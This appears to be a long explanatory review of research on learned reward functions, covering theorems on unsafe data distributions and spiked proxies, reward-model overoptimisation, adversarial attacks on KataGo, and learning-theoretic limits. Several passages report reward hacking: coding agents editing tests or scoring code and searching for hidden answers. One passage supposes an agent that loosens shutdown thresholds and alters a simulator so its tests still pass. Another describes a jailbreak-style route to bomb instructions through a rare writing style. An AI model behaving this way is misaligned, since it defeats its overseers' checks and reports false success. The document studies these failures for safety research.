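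In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) define when a data distribution is safe, given a permitted average error, *a*, and a permitted loss, *L*. A distribution is safe if every reward model with an average error of at most *a* on it leads to a loss below *L* when a policy maximises that model perfectly. They measure the error as a fraction of the range of the true reward, and the loss on a scale where the best policy scores 0 and the worst scores 1. A single reward model that meets the error limit but leads to a loss of *L* or more makes the distribution unsafe, even if no training run would ever produce that model.

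The first result is encouraging. If the data give every state-action pair a positive probability, then for any permitted loss above zero, a small enough average error makes the distribution safe. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri explains that as the average error shrinks towards zero, the reward model must approach the true reward at every pair, until both have the same best policies.

But the error may have to be absurdly small. Fluri and colleagues prove that a distribution is safe if

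a < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of totals / range of rewards) × (probability of the rarest pair) × L.

The range of totals is the difference in total discounted reward between the best and worst policies, and the range of rewards is the difference between the highest and lowest reward for a single step. Since the range of totals is at most the range of rewards divided by 1 − γ, the factors before the probability come to at most 0.71. With a million equally likely pairs and a permitted loss of 0.1, the average error has to be below about 0.00000007. This limit is close to the one for a million options and can't be relaxed by more than a factor of √2.

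A slightly weaker version follows from the two-epsilon bound, 2ε/(1 − γ). Each pair's error is at most the average error divided by that pair's probability, so the uniform error ε is at most the average error divided by the probability of the rarest pair. Substituting this limit for ε gives the same formula with 2 in place of √2. The encouraging result is therefore essentially the uniform bound, with a uniform error that may be very large.

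If a chatbot's reply has 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10^400 possible replies to a single prompt, so the rarest prompt-reply pair must have a probability of 10^−400 or less. No test set could show that an average error was that small.

Fluri and colleagues then fix the permitted average error, a, and ask which distributions are unsafe. A distribution is unsafe if some policy has a loss of at least L and the distribution assigns a combined probability below a to all the state-action pairs that policy ever visits. The proof uses a reward model that gives the highest possible reward to every pair the bad policy visits and equals the true reward everywhere else. Its average error stays below a because it is wrong only on those rare pairs. Under this model, the bad policy appears to earn the highest possible reward at every step, so no policy scores better.

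Lukas Fluri illustrates this with a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The training data contain many harmful answers, and the reward model scores them low. But harmful answers can be written in many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. That style hardly ever appears in the data, so the reward model can score harmful answers written that way highly with almost no increase in its average error. Training the chatbot against this reward model may then teach it to give bomb instructions in that style.

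Collecting more data on the missing style may not be enough, because there may be too many styles. Suppose the permitted average error is 1%, and there are 100 bad policies that never visit any of the same pairs. The probabilities that a data distribution gives to each policy's pairs can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one policy gets 1% or less. Any distribution the developers choose is therefore unsafe. In general, Fluri and colleagues show that if the permitted average error is a, no safe distribution exists when there are at least 1/a such policies, each with a loss of at least L. They think this is fairly common, since each rare style of harmful answer could provide another policy.

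More data can still help by lowering the average error developers can reach, but changing the data distribution cannot remove the problem while that error stays fixed. For a policy that maximises the reward model without restriction, Fluri and colleagues also found a set of linear inequalities that determines exactly whether a data distribution is safe. Applying this test requires knowing the true reward, which would make the reward model unnecessary.

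### Do penalties for unfamiliar behaviour help?

Developers who use RLHF usually subtract a penalty from the reward model's score. The penalty grows as the chatbot's behaviour moves away from a reference policy, typically the chatbot as it was before this stage of training. This should keep the chatbot's answers closer to the kinds that the data cover.

With such a penalty, the trained policy has a smaller loss than the reference policy if the data cover every pair and the average error is small enough. This assumes that the reference policy could be improved even after subtracting the penalty. As before, the required error may be too small to achieve.

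The discouraging result also holds with a penalty. Fluri and colleagues show that the data are unsafe if a worst-possible deterministic policy visits only pairs whose combined probability is at most a/(1 + C), where C is a finite number that depends on the problem, the permitted loss and the penalty. A reward model can still mislead training, but only if its false rewards are large enough to outweigh the penalty. Larger errors add more to the average error, so they have to occur on rarer pairs. A density cap, by contrast, holds however large the false rewards are.

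Fluri and colleagues prove a similar result for RLHF itself, with preferences between pairs of answers and the usual penalty for departing from the reference policy. It applies when every prompt has at least one bad answer that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. They expect this condition to hold in practice, because language models put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible answers. The reference policy also generates the answers that people compare, so the reward model learns least about the answers that policy rarely gives.

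### How many wrong scores does a catastrophe need?

Fluri and colleagues assume a policy that perfectly maximises the reward model, with or without a penalty. Cross and colleagues instead study an optimiser whose power, k, gradually increases. The optimiser turns an initial probability distribution over states into a new one, which depends on k and on the function it optimises, which gives each state a score. At k = 0 the distribution doesn't change. As k rises, the expected score never falls, and as k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states with scores close to the highest available.

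One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k × score) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At the railway junction, the proxy's only error is scoring the crash at 1.0 instead of 0. If all four settings start equally likely, the optimiser has the following effect.

| Optimising power, k | Chance of a crash | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|
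| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.006 |

A weak optimiser does little harm with this proxy, and a strong one almost always causes a crash.

Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic if expected true utility falls to that of the worst state as optimisation power increases without limit. This must hold for every optimiser and every starting distribution that gives every state a nonzero probability. They also define partial catastrophes, in which expected true utility ends up at or below some level η. Marklund and colleagues measured catastrophe relative to the value of the future without the agent, whereas η is just a level of true utility.

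The definition is demanding. If the proxy scored both the crash and the best setting at 1.0, it would not count as catastrophic, because an optimiser might end up at either, but anyone using it would still have reason to worry.

In their finite model, all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and training limits only the fraction of states on which the proxy and the true utility differ. Suppose some states are better than others, but all have a true utility below 1. A catastrophic proxy then exists as soon as the limit allows a single wrong state. The proxy can give the worst state a score of 1, the highest of any state, and match the true utility everywhere else. At the railway junction, one wrong state is a disagreement rate of one in four. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, so even a limit of one in a million allows a catastrophic proxy.

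Perfect states, those with a true utility of exactly 1, appear to offer some protection. The proxy can't score any state above 1, so it can rank the worst state above the perfect ones only by scoring every perfect state too low. If the true utility takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy therefore needs one more wrong score than there are perfect states. With 1,000 perfect states among a million, that is 1,001 errors, or about 0.1% of all states.

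This protection is limited, because one wrong score can still make the worst state tie with the perfect ones, and the optimiser may then choose it. The protection also depends on the cap at 1. If the proxy could score above 1, a single error could again rank the worst state above the perfect ones.

### How thin can a spike be?

Real states vary gradually, so Cross and colleagues test whether a continuous true utility would rule out isolated errors. In their model, a state is a point in a cube with one dimension for each way the world can vary. The true utility and the proxy are both continuous, and both reach 0 and 1. Training ensures that the two functions differ by more than α with probability below β when states are drawn from the data distribution.

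Cross and colleagues prove by construction that a catastrophic proxy exists for any positive α and β, however small.

- Start with the true utility, and raise its lowest values and lower its highest values by at most α/2. These changes are too small to count as disagreements, and every score is now below 1.
- Choose a state with a true utility of 0, and add a narrow spike there that rises to a score of 1.
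- Choose another state, and add a narrow dip that falls to 0, so that the proxy still uses the whole scale.
- Shrink the spike and the dip until the data distribution gives them a combined probability below β.

The tip of the spike is now the only state with a score of 1. A powerful enough optimiser puts nearly all the probability close to the tip, where the true utility is almost 0.

Suppose states are numbers from 0 to 1, each state's true utility is the number itself, and the data are evenly spread. The proxy has a spike at state 0 and a dip around state 0.5. When α is 0.01 and β is 0.001, the spike is narrow enough if it falls from 1 at state 0 to about 0.005 at state 0.0003. The dip extends the same distance on either side of state 0.5. The average error is only about 0.0003, yet maximising the proxy leads to state 0, the worst state.

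In this example, the spike is more than 3,000 times as steep as the true utility. A limit on steepness would rule it out, but the theorem imposes none. With many dimensions, the spike needn't be steep. If a world has 100 dimensions and its worst state is at the centre of the cube, a spike there with a radius of almost 0.5 has a slope of only about 2 and takes up less than 10^−69 of the volume. The spike reaches nearly to the faces of the cube, but evenly spread data would almost never include a state inside it.

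The uniform bound requires a disagreement rate of exactly zero. If α is 0.01, the proxy is then never wrong by more than 0.01, and maximising it gives a true utility of at least 0.98. If the permitted rate is any number above zero, even 10^−100, this guarantee disappears and true utility can fall to 0. Random tests can show that the rate is probably low, but no finite number of them can show that it is zero.

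This also explains why Fluri and colleagues could find a safe average error and Cross and colleagues couldn't. With finitely many state-action pairs, the rarest pair can have a positive probability, and the permitted error is proportional to that probability. In the continuous model, each exact state has probability zero, so the same reasoning gives a permitted error of zero.

Testing the proxy directly on the worst state doesn't help much. If all the data come from that state, the proxy can't be badly wrong there, so Cross and colleagues agree that a total catastrophe is impossible. But the proxy can still greatly overrate a neighbouring state that is almost as bad. For any level of true utility above zero, some proxy that passes the test leads to an outcome at or below that level.

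### How likely is such a proxy?

These theorems show that a bad proxy can pass the test, but not that training would produce one. Both groups accept this. Lukas Fluri writes that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and that nobody yet knows how much of the trouble with RLHF comes from the failures the paper describes. Fluri calls the results "weak evidence" that current methods are not mature enough for high-stakes use. The results may help explain why jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to misbehave, are so hard to eliminate. But people usually find jailbreaks by searching for odd prompts, so jailbreaks don't show that training steered the chatbot towards a flaw in the reward model.

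The theorem about RLHF uses the same form of feedback and penalty as RLHF, but it covers every reward model with a small enough error, however odd, not only those a neural network would be likely to learn. Fluri therefore goes a little too far in suggesting that the theorem deals with the tendencies of a particular training method.

Cross and colleagues also concede that their spiked proxy is "not particularly natural", and they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned with people's values if the test is strict. To say how likely a catastrophe is, they would need a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce.

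One candidate is a simplicity prior, which gives more probability to functions that a shorter computer program can produce. It seems to favour the true utility over the same function with a spike. *The probability of an event under a simplicity prior*, a follow-up to the paper, shows that a simplicity prior alone doesn't determine the probability of catastrophe, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. For example, a language could reserve its shortest program for printing one catastrophic proxy and require every other program to begin with a certain string of 20 bits. A random program would then be far more likely to print that proxy than anything else. Reserving the shortest program for a good proxy would make the good proxy the most likely instead. Without a reason to prefer one language, the probability of catastrophe can be almost anything between 0 and 1.

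The argument shows that an appeal to simplicity can't rule out disaster until someone connects simplicity to a real training method. It doesn't show that disaster is likely, because nobody trains a network in a language invented to favour disaster. A reader of the follow-up raised a separate doubt, commenting that a value function learned from a massive amount of data might be about as complex as the data, in which case a preference for simple functions would be the wrong starting point.

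A proxy like the spiked one can also arise by chance, and a single bad error is enough to make a maximiser choose a worthless option. Suppose training makes mistakes at random, and each of a million options has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being worthless but scoring above every good option. We should expect about ten such options, and the chance of having none is only about 1 in 22,000. The proxy would be right about almost every option, but a maximiser would almost always choose a worthless one.

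Real errors are not independent, and this could make the outcome better or worse. A network that has learned from thousands of examples that crashes are bad will probably give a low score to a kind of crash it has never seen, but if it has learned only that damaged trains are bad, it may be wrong about every crash that leaves the trains intact. Which of these happens depends on how trained networks generalise, and we can learn more about that by measuring actual reward models than from theorems covering every possible proxy.

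## What happens when learned reward models are optimised hard?

Researchers can test a reward model by optimising against it harder and harder while tracking the true score of the results. If the model's errors are small on every answer, a perfect optimiser's true score can fall only slightly short of the best possible. Ordinary random noise should slow the gains without reversing them. A true score that rises and then falls therefore suggests that the model makes large errors on the answers that optimisation favours.

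### The rise and fall of the gold score

Finding the true score of every answer would take an enormous number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This model had 6 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of chatbot answers, held back a tenth of the pairs for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

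They optimised each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from a chatbot and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, whereas reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself. In both cases they measured the distance from the original chatbot by the KL divergence, which is zero if every answer has the same probability as before and grows as the probabilities change. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fitted the gold score, R:

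- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain over the original chatbot, in standard deviations of the gold score. α governs the early rise and β the later fall. For best-of-n, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. Keeping the best of 10 answers then gains 0.90, and the best of 100 gains 1.18. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and drops to 1.16 with 60,000, although the proxy score of the chosen answer keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it held at n = 60,000.

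Larger proxies did better. Under reinforcement learning, α was about the same for all proxy sizes but β shrank as the proxy grew, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data also helped, though less predictably. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger chatbot didn't make the problem worse. One with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

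Could small errors everywhere explain the fall? Gao and colleagues considered a proxy equal to the gold score plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score brings, on average, a gain in gold score of

variance of gold score / (variance of gold score + variance of noise).

With equal variances, that is half a point. The gain can be small but never negative, and roughly the same holds if the noise stays within narrow limits. The gold score did fall, so Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where extra length helps. This explanation is plausible, but the curve alone doesn't prove it, because noise that is occasionally enormous could also make the gold score fall.

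The gold model is also only a substitute for people. The experiment can't show where people's labels differ from what they want, and Gao and colleagues thought their chatbots were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train the chatbot directly on comparisons, with the language model GPT-4 judging the results.

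### Do newer and larger reward models narrow the gap?

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the best-of-n experiment with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and looked for the n that gave the highest average gold score.

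That peak rose roughly in proportion to the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, against 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. Growth in proportion to log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the slowness. In the theory behind it, the gain can't exceed

σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)),

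where σ is the standard deviation of the true scores and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises this ceiling by only 37%.

The same theory implies that a shortage of data need not cause a decline. An ideal proxy would give an average score to any answer the data provide no information about. The proxy's expected score would then equal the expected true score, and further optimisation would neither help nor harm. Optimisation does harm only if the proxy overrates answers the data don't cover. Aouad and colleagues only selected among, or reweighted, answers from an existing chatbot, and they leave tests with human preferences and trained policies to future work.

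Training a policy can reverse the ranking of two reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge which of two stories was better, then trained other models to write stories the judges preferred. Some judges reasoned in writing before each verdict, and others answered immediately. The gold judge had 32 billion parameters, was trained on Reddit votes, and agreed with 79% of held-out votes.

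A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of human stories is a poor guide to how well a model will write after training against that judge. The judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often on human stories than the judges that answered at once. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the gold judge rated the models trained against the judges that answered at once as better writers. In one experiment, training against a judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better writer than training against a later version of the same judge with 82.3%.

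Larger judges did help. When a writer with 4 billion parameters trained under judges that answered immediately, increasing the judge from 4 to 14 billion parameters raised the writer's peak Elo rating from 1,488 to 1,719. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of that size means winning about four in five comparisons. But ratings often fell after their peak, by an average of 60 points under judges that answered immediately and 130 under judges that reasoned first.

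Raychev and colleagues think it possible that the judges went wrong on stories unlike the human ones they had learned from, but they didn't establish this. Their gold judge may have the same weakness, since it also learned only from human stories. In one configuration with a high gold rating, 94% of the stories began with the same line. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, those from the judges that answered at once won 42, which is too close to half to show which were better.

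Another recent approach replaces a single overall score with a rubric, a list of criteria that a model checks one by one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained this way on medical questions and tested on harder questions from outside its training set. The trained model's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score rose to 72%. The average gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. Since an average can't exceed the largest value, the proxy must have overrated at least one answer by 44 points or more. With an error that large, the two-epsilon bound allows a loss of 88 points out of 100, so it is almost useless.

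A better checker doesn't fully solve this, because the rubric can omit something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three leading models compared a medical chatbot's answers before and after training. They preferred the trained chatbot on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged the answers as a whole. The rubric rewarded complete coverage but did much less to penalise padding, irrelevance and factual mistakes. This resembles Neth's planner, who maximised happiness and ended up with no beauty. The error can become large even with familiar kinds of answer, such as long and rambling ones, because training increases what the rubric rewards much more than what it leaves out.

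### Where are the errors?

A more direct test is to keep the chatbot among familiar answers and see whether the decline goes away. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares two ways of restraining a chatbot. The usual method penalises KL divergence from the original chatbot. The other estimates which answers the reward model's data cover and keeps the chatbot among them, however far it moves from the original. This second method avoided over-optimisation even at large KL divergences, while the usual penalty failed at smaller ones. This is good evidence that unfamiliarity was the problem, because staying among familiar answers would not have helped if the reward model's errors had been just as bad there.

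It also fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty worked much like early stopping. For a given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. KL divergence doesn't show whether a policy has moved a long way among answers the data cover well or a short way into a region they don't cover at all.

More data of the same kind may not remove the errors either. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a reward model that is too simple to match human preferences exactly. Training finds the best fit to the original chatbot's answers, but as the chatbot changes, a different fit would be better. Even unlimited comparisons of the original answers would not correct this. Fresh comparisons of the chatbot's current answers can help, but according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026),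 the benefit shrinks with each round.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) derives a formula for how a distorted proxy affects the final result, and finds that errors in scoring the best answers do by far the most damage. A proxy with such errors can look acceptable at a small KL divergence and then lead to a collapse as the divergence grows. Average accuracy can hide these errors. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that a reward model that judges robots from images has hidden errors of this kind on the outcomes that optimisation makes more common.

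### Reusing a learned reward

Even ordinary states can be unfamiliar to a reward model. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained agents in the usual way, with the reward model learning from comparisons of the agent's behaviour while the agent learned from the reward model. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. If the reward model had learned the goal, the new agent should have done about as well as the original.

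New agents trained on the learned reward model often did much worse than the original agent. In HalfCheetah, a simulation of a running robot, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original agent trained alongside the reward model, from 1 million to 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. Longer training made the original agent better but the new agents worse. They hypothesise that a skilled agent mostly produces examples of good running, so the reward model gets too few examples of the clumsy movement with which every new agent begins. The effect did not appear in a simpler environment.

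The errors are easier to see in that environment, which had two rooms and rewarded the agent for staying in the inner one. The original agents seldom left that room, so the data contained little about the outer one, and the neural network sometimes assigned very high rewards there by accident. New agents trained on a single network varied widely, and many earned almost nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks instead, every new agent did at least as well as the original. The networks made different mistakes in the outer room, so averaging reduced the falsely high rewards. These were small simulations with simple true rewards, and McKinney and colleagues don't claim that averaging would work as well at larger scale.

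Later results are more encouraging. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests a method that uses people's preferences to correct a flawed reward function. New agents trained on the repaired functions achieved nearly the best possible results in controlling traffic, managing a simulated pandemic and regulating blood glucose. In the glucose task, however, performance got worse when the new agents trained for much longer than the agents used during the repair. The repair had apparently left errors that only show up with more optimisation.

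### A Go program that misjudges rare positions

Go is a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, estimates the chance of winning from any position with a neural network trained on games it played against itself. This learned value function works very well in ordinary play. KataGo combines the estimates with a search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

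Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays far better than the best humans. Yet human amateurs could beat the attacker. It won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

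KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The old attack soon stopped working, but researchers kept finding new variants of it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested two later versions of KataGo and tried further repairs. The table gives the results for attacks that use a ring.

| Version of KataGo | Attack | Visits | Attacker's wins |
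|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before repair | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, repaired | Original | 32 | 0 of 50 games |
| May 2023, repaired | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, further training | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, further training | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and repair | New | 512 | 81% |

The repairs did make KataGo harder to beat, especially when it searched more. The attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won only 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI. The original attack had won 72% of games against the unrepaired program even at 10 million visits. But no repair was complete. One new attack, which didn't involve rings, got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly and won 91% of games at 512 visits. Replacing the network with one of a quite different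 design didn't solve the problem either.

The value function's errors here were nearly as large as possible, but only in positions that almost never arose in ordinary games. After training on some of those positions, the program could still misjudge others that looked much the same to a human, such as a ring of a slightly different size or one with a different group inside it.

Such errors may do little harm when nobody is looking for them. KataGo came out in 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited these weaknesses before they did. KataGo chose its moves to maximise a badly flawed estimate, yet it beat nearly everyone. The flaw mattered once another optimiser steered the game towards it. Go is therefore strong evidence that large errors can remain in an excellent value function, but weaker evidence that an optimiser with no opponent would encounter them.

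### Coding agents that change the tests

An AI system that writes software often gets its reward from automated tests, which run the program and check its output. The true goal is a program that works, and the proxy is the share of tests it passes. In June 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that some leading models had tried to raise their scores on programming and AI research tasks by modifying the tests or the scoring code. They often succeeded, although METR had tried to design the tasks so that cheating wouldn't work.

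Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built *EvilGenie*, a set of programming problems that made such cheating easy. An agent could edit the test file or write a program that just contained the expected answers. To detect this, Gabor and colleagues used tests hidden from the agent, a check for changes to the test file, and a language model that read the code. They found explicit cheating by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

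An error that is small everywhere can't explain these cases. If a working program is worth 1 and a useless one 0, a useless program with rewritten tests scores 1 instead of 0. The tests may be an excellent guide to ordinary attempts at the problem, but whoever wrote them assumed that nobody would change them.

An agent's incentive to cheat depends on whether it can solve the problem honestly. If it can, cheating gains it nothing, since both routes earn full marks. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses tasks that no program can pass without cheating. Leading models often cheated on them, and stronger models generally cheated more. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models hard but solvable problems and removed the answers from the environment. Nearly every model still searched for the answers, for example in the project's history or elsewhere on the computer, and these attempts were concentrated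 on the hardest problems.

Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments where the answer was available. If so, the models were already familiar with cheating, though the people who wrote the tests were not. An optimiser that has had plenty of practice at cheating is more dangerous than one that has to discover it by chance.

Stronger models don't always cheat more. Cawley reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (December 2026) that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The tests can still be a bad proxy even if a model doesn't exploit them. Cheating may have become rarer because developers changed what the models try to do, rather than because they fixed the tests.

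### When hard optimisation did no harm

Some reward models have stayed accurate as the policy changed. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a language model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained on questions with known answers, and its reward was a judge's estimate of the chance that each answer was right. The judge never saw the answer key, but the researchers used the key to check all 25,600 answers in each run. The average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 steps, so the model did not learn to inflate its score.

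This test was fairly mild. It ran for only 100 steps, while training in *Rubric Dropout* ran for 600 and the decline began around step 240. In 57% of the groups of answers used for training, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so the model could learn almost nothing from them. The correctness of an answer may also be easier to judge than the quality of a story.

But Raychev and colleagues found a similar result with stories. They varied the strength of the term that keeps the writer model close to its original behaviour. Reducing it to a fiftieth of its highest value raised the model's peak gold rating from about 378 to 1,122, and the weakest setting they tried worked best. Loosening the constraint improved the stories, at least by the gold judge's ratings and over the 260 or so steps they recorded. A developer who had kept the model close to its starting point for fear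 of over-optimisation would have missed most of that gain.

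## Could a learned utility function be accurate everywhere that matters?

KataGo's value function and several learned reward models had large errors on the states that optimisation led to. Better training might remove such errors, or they might be unavoidable for anyone who learns a utility function from a limited number of examples. Which is true depends mainly on what the learner knows about the true utility before seeing any examples.

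### The cost of accuracy without structure

Suppose a state of the world is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and all we know about the true utility is that it never changes abruptly. For example, if no number in the list changes by more than 0.1, utility changes by at most 0.1. To learn every state's utility to within 0.1, we could divide the cube of possible states into small cubes with sides of 0.2 and find the true utility at the centre of each. No number in a state would then differ by more than 0.1 from the same number at the centre of its small cube, so we could use the centre's utility for the whole small cube.

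Five small cubes fit along each dimension, so this takes 5^d samples. That is nearly 10 million in 10 dimensions and about 8 × 10^69 in 100.

No set of fewer than 5^d samples can guarantee accuracy to within 0.1 everywhere. Each sample determines the utility to within 0.1 only inside a cube of side 0.2 around it, and fewer than 5^d such cubes can't cover the space. Suppose every sampled utility is 0.5. At a state outside all the cubes, the true utility could be slightly above 0.6 or slightly below 0.4, and no single guess is within 0.1 of both.

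Even a very smooth function can take too many samples to approximate accurately everywhere. The survey *Approximation of Functions* (Krieg and Ullrich, 2026) describes a class of infinitely smooth functions whose values and partial derivatives all stay between −1 and 1. Guessing 0 everywhere gives an error of at most 1 without any samples, but in 100 dimensions, guaranteeing any smaller uniform error takes at least 2^50 samples, or about 10^15. With fewer samples, some function in the class is 0 at every sampled state but reaches 1 or −1 at another.

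Choosing the samples at random doesn't remove this exponential growth either, though it works well for estimating averages. If a function stays between −1 and 1, 10,000 random samples typically give its average to within 0.01, in any number of dimensions. Developers can therefore measure a proxy's average error with relatively few samples, even when measuring its largest error would take too many.

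Winter Cross, who worked on the theorem about spiked proxies, draws a similar conclusion. Cross accepts that limiting the largest gap between proxy and true utility would exclude the worst proxies, and that a tighter limit would exclude more. But guaranteeing such a limit seems infeasible to Cross, because changing either function in one tiny region can drastically change the largest gap. This is a good reason to doubt that testing alone could ever establish uniform accuracy. The argument is weaker if we know that both functions have a form that rules out such isolated changes.

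### How much information does a safe proxy need?

A safe choice doesn't require accuracy everywhere, so it may require much less information about the true utility. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study how many bits of this information a proxy must contain for the agent's choice to turn out acceptably on average. Even with this weaker requirement, they reach a pessimistic conclusion. In their model, a designer settles on a proxy before knowing which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about. The agent then learns how the world works and maximises the proxy.

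In this model, a result is catastrophic if its expected true utility falls below a threshold between two reference points. The upper point is the best expected result that a policy chosen in complete ignorance can achieve. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The lower point is the best expected result when a very capable agent pursues a goal chosen in complete ignorance. The danger comes from the agent's competence, because such an agent might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

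A toy version shows where the bits go. Imagine an endless list of outcomes, each of which is safe with probability q and worth 1, or else unsafe and worth 0. The agent can bring about any given outcome with probability p. We can picture this as a lottery in which every outcome gets one of 1/p colours at random, and the agent can then bring about only the outcomes of one randomly drawn colour. The designer doesn't know which colour will come up, so the proxy has to be ready for all of them. For each colour, its favourite outcome must have a good chance of being safe. Raising that chance from q to an average of V takes at least

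(1/p) × [V log(V/q) + (1 − V) log((1 − V)/(1 − q))]

bits, with logarithms to base 2. The bracket is the cost for one colour, and 1/p is the number of colours.

If one outcome in a million is safe and we want a 50% chance of safety, the bracket comes to about 9 bits. If the agent can bring about any given outcome with a probability of one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 9 billion bits, slightly more than a gigabyte.

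The general theorem has the same form. V becomes the catastrophe threshold, and q becomes the lower reference point plus half the standard deviation of the true utility that results there. For each outcome, the best chance a capable agent would have of bringing it about is averaged over the ways the world might be, and p is the highest of these averages.

A gigabyte is not much data for machine learning, so the pessimistic conclusion depends on much larger numbers. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that maintains a company's software. An outcome is the whole future sequence of requests, data and logs, and they suggest that specifying one might take terabytes. The proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case the first choices turned out to be impossible. That could take millions of terabytes, which would be prohibitive.

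But the bracket depends on how rare safe outcomes are, and a long description doesn't make an outcome rare. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, picking out a safe one takes about 10 bits, even if describing it in full would take a terabyte. The terabyte estimate is reasonable only if almost every detail must be right for the outcome to be safe.

### How strong are the independence assumptions?

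The theorem assumes that the utilities of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one train crash is bad learns nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version that allows some generalisation by sorting outcomes into known groups. All the outcomes in a group have the same utility, but the utilities of different groups are still independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the agent's chance of achieving some outcome in a group.

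They argue that this barely helps, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, an agent that can't achieve one outcome in a group can't achieve any of the others, so p doesn't change. At the opposite extreme, whether the agent can achieve one outcome is independent of whether it can achieve the others. If a group contains a billion outcomes and the agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to achieve each, the chance that it can achieve at least one is 63%, and the factor 1/p falls from a billion to 1.6.

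For broad groups, the second case seems closer to the truth. An electricity grid can run safely through next year in many ways, and an agent that can't manage one of them can probably manage another. The hard part is that the safe group must be known, so the agent must already be able to tell which futures belong in it. Marklund and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A proxy that grouped this future with a well-run grid would be useless.

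The theorem also assumes that what people value is independent of what an agent could bring about. This is doubtful, since people evolved in the world they live in and have spent a long time improving it. In the later paper that defines catastrophic performance, Marklund and colleagues give the example of oxygen, which people need and Earth has. If good outcomes tend to be attainable ones, the designer may need to supply less information than the theorem implies.

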